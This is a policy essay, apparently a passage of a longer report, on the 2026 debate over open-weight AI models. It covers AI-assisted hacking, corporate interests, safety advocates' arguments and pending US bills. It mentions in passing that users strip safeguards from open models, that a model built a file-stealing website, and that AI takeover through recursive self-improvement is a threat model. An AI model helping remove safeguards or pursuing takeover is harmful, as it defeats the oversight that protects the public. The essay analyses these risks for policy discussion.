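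One of his examples shows why a capable model doesn't lead directly to disaster. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, which is made by Mozilla, another signatory. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site before Mozilla fixed the flaw.

By late November there was better evidence of real attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

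The warnings of more attacks were right, but the most dramatic predictions have not come true so far. It is unclear from the report how much open weights contributed to the attacks, because some attackers used resold access instead, and others might have done the same if GLM-5.3 had stayed closed.

### Sellers of models and sellers of chips

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, and that Amodei denied it. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic earns its money by selling access to models that nobody can download, and a free model of similar quality would push its prices down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, which would have helped Anthropic commercially.

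Nvidia has the opposite interest. A company with $100,000 for an AI project might normally spend $60,000 of it on fees for a closed model. If it can download a model for free instead, it has more to spend on the computers that run it. Economists call this commoditising a complement, which means making one product cheap so that people buy more of another. Truth on the Market argues that there is nothing wrong with this, because if customers prefer the free model, the closed one was not worth its price.

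Nvidia went further on 27 July and launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which describes open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The alliance accepts that the world needs closed models too. Amodei's first proposal, to stop selling powerful chips to China, would take customers away from Nvidia, so Nvidia's dispute with Anthropic was also about chip sales.

Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights. This fits Anthropic and Nvidia, but it fits Google and OpenAI less well, since both signed the letter even though they sell mostly closed models. They may have had little to lose by signing, because the letter did not commit any company to publishing its best model, and both could gain goodwill from developers.

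Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. Smaller parties also had interests, including companies that host open models, which lose business if the government restricts those models. Several of these companies signed the letter.

### Safety advocates in 2026

Some openness advocates assumed that safety groups were behind the talk of a ban. Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read by people who worry about superintelligent AI, denied this in August. It said most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral and it knew of none that had made open weights the centre of its campaign. A few had proposed policies that would rule out some open models, but they treated this as an unfortunate side effect.

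Others wanted more urgency. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that the safeguards closed companies rely on offer almost no protection in open models, partly because many developers include few of them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of model versions on Hugging Face from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards. It also objects that each developer decides alone whether to release a model, without shared standards.

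Stephen Casper, who studies how to make open models safer, argued that anyone who takes AI safety seriously has to take the risks of open weights seriously. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, he cited the Internet Watch Foundation's evidence that offenders prefer open models for making child abuse images. This existing abuse is much closer to the performers' complaints about deepfakes than to the fear of superintelligence.

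Astral Codex Ten argued for waiting before campaigning to ban open models. It estimated that open models trail closed ones by about six months, so closed models would reveal any danger first. It also expected small disasters before large ones. An open model that doubles the deadliness of a biological attack should appear before one that multiplies it by a thousand, and the government would act after the first few deaths. Campaigning for a ban before then would use up political goodwill that safety advocates need for preventing an AI takeover, which might come without any such warning. The blog also saw real value in people owning their AI instead of renting it from a few companies.

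This strategy depends on the small disaster coming first. The blog conceded that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt between the release of the mildly dangerous model and the extremely dangerous one. A ban after the first attack also could not stop the model the attacker had used, only later ones.

In November, danielms (2026) argued in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that campaigners should concentrate on closed laboratories. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, and discloses at the top that its author works at a company that serves open-weight models. The author thinks the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors until nobody can contain them. On this view, open models aren't yet capable enough to start the process, and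 their users lack the huge computing power it requires. The author therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, which doesn't require a ban on open weights.

The argument is persuasive about who could start such a process first, but it doesn't address hacking or biological weapons, where a model can do harm without improving itself. The author thinks the gap is probably widening, while Raschka's figure for December is only three months. Both could be right, because Raschka compared models the public can use and the LessWrong post is about the companies' in-house models. Stopping the closed laboratories would also let open developers catch up unless the same limit applied to them.

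Many people inside those laboratories shared the worry. Willison reports that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. OpenAI had just signed the letter defending open weights.

### The bills in Congress

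The best-known of the federal bills is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, the day before the industry letter. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes duties that depend on the developer's size, such as publishing model descriptions and managing risks. The bill grew out of a longer June draft that included studies of cybersecurity focused on open-source models, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post welcoming the bill, praised Congress for moving from draft to bill in only seven weeks.

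By 4 December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and members of Congress had put forward two other major proposals, but none of the three was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further by pausing advanced AI development.

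| Bill | Main difference from the others | Likely consequence for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator would have to block a dangerous model before release to have much effect |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Developers would probably have to show that the model is safe without removable safeguards |
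| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Developers might face claims over copies they can't monitor or correct |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause on advanced development | New open and closed models would stop alike, and published weights would stay in use |

The consequences in the last column follow from how open models work, and the final wording could change them. The effect of the SAFE AI Act's liability rule is the hardest to predict. If someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and lets it run unsupervised, and it causes damage, a court would have to decide whether the developer or the user was at fault. The developer of a closed model faces that question less often, because it can stop customers from altering the model in this way.

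Enforcement abroad is a problem for all of them. The government could refuse to approve a Chinese model and keep it off American cloud services, but it couldn't stop Z.AI from publishing the weights in China or an attacker from downloading them there. This is why Amodei wanted testing to be global.

The bills respond to the dangers that safety advocates describe. A separate bill, the CLEAR Act, addresses creators' demand to know what models were trained on. Senator Adam Schiff sponsored both the CLEAR Act and the MONITOR Act. If both became law, a developer might have to disclose copyrighted works to one office and obtain safety approval from another before releasing a model.

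None of the three regulatory proposals would override stronger state laws, which gives performers a practical reason to care about them even if their main interest is consent. If Congress passes any of the three, California's rules on digital replicas, which SAG-AFTRA fought for, should survive, as should its requirement for hidden marks in AI-made images and recordings.
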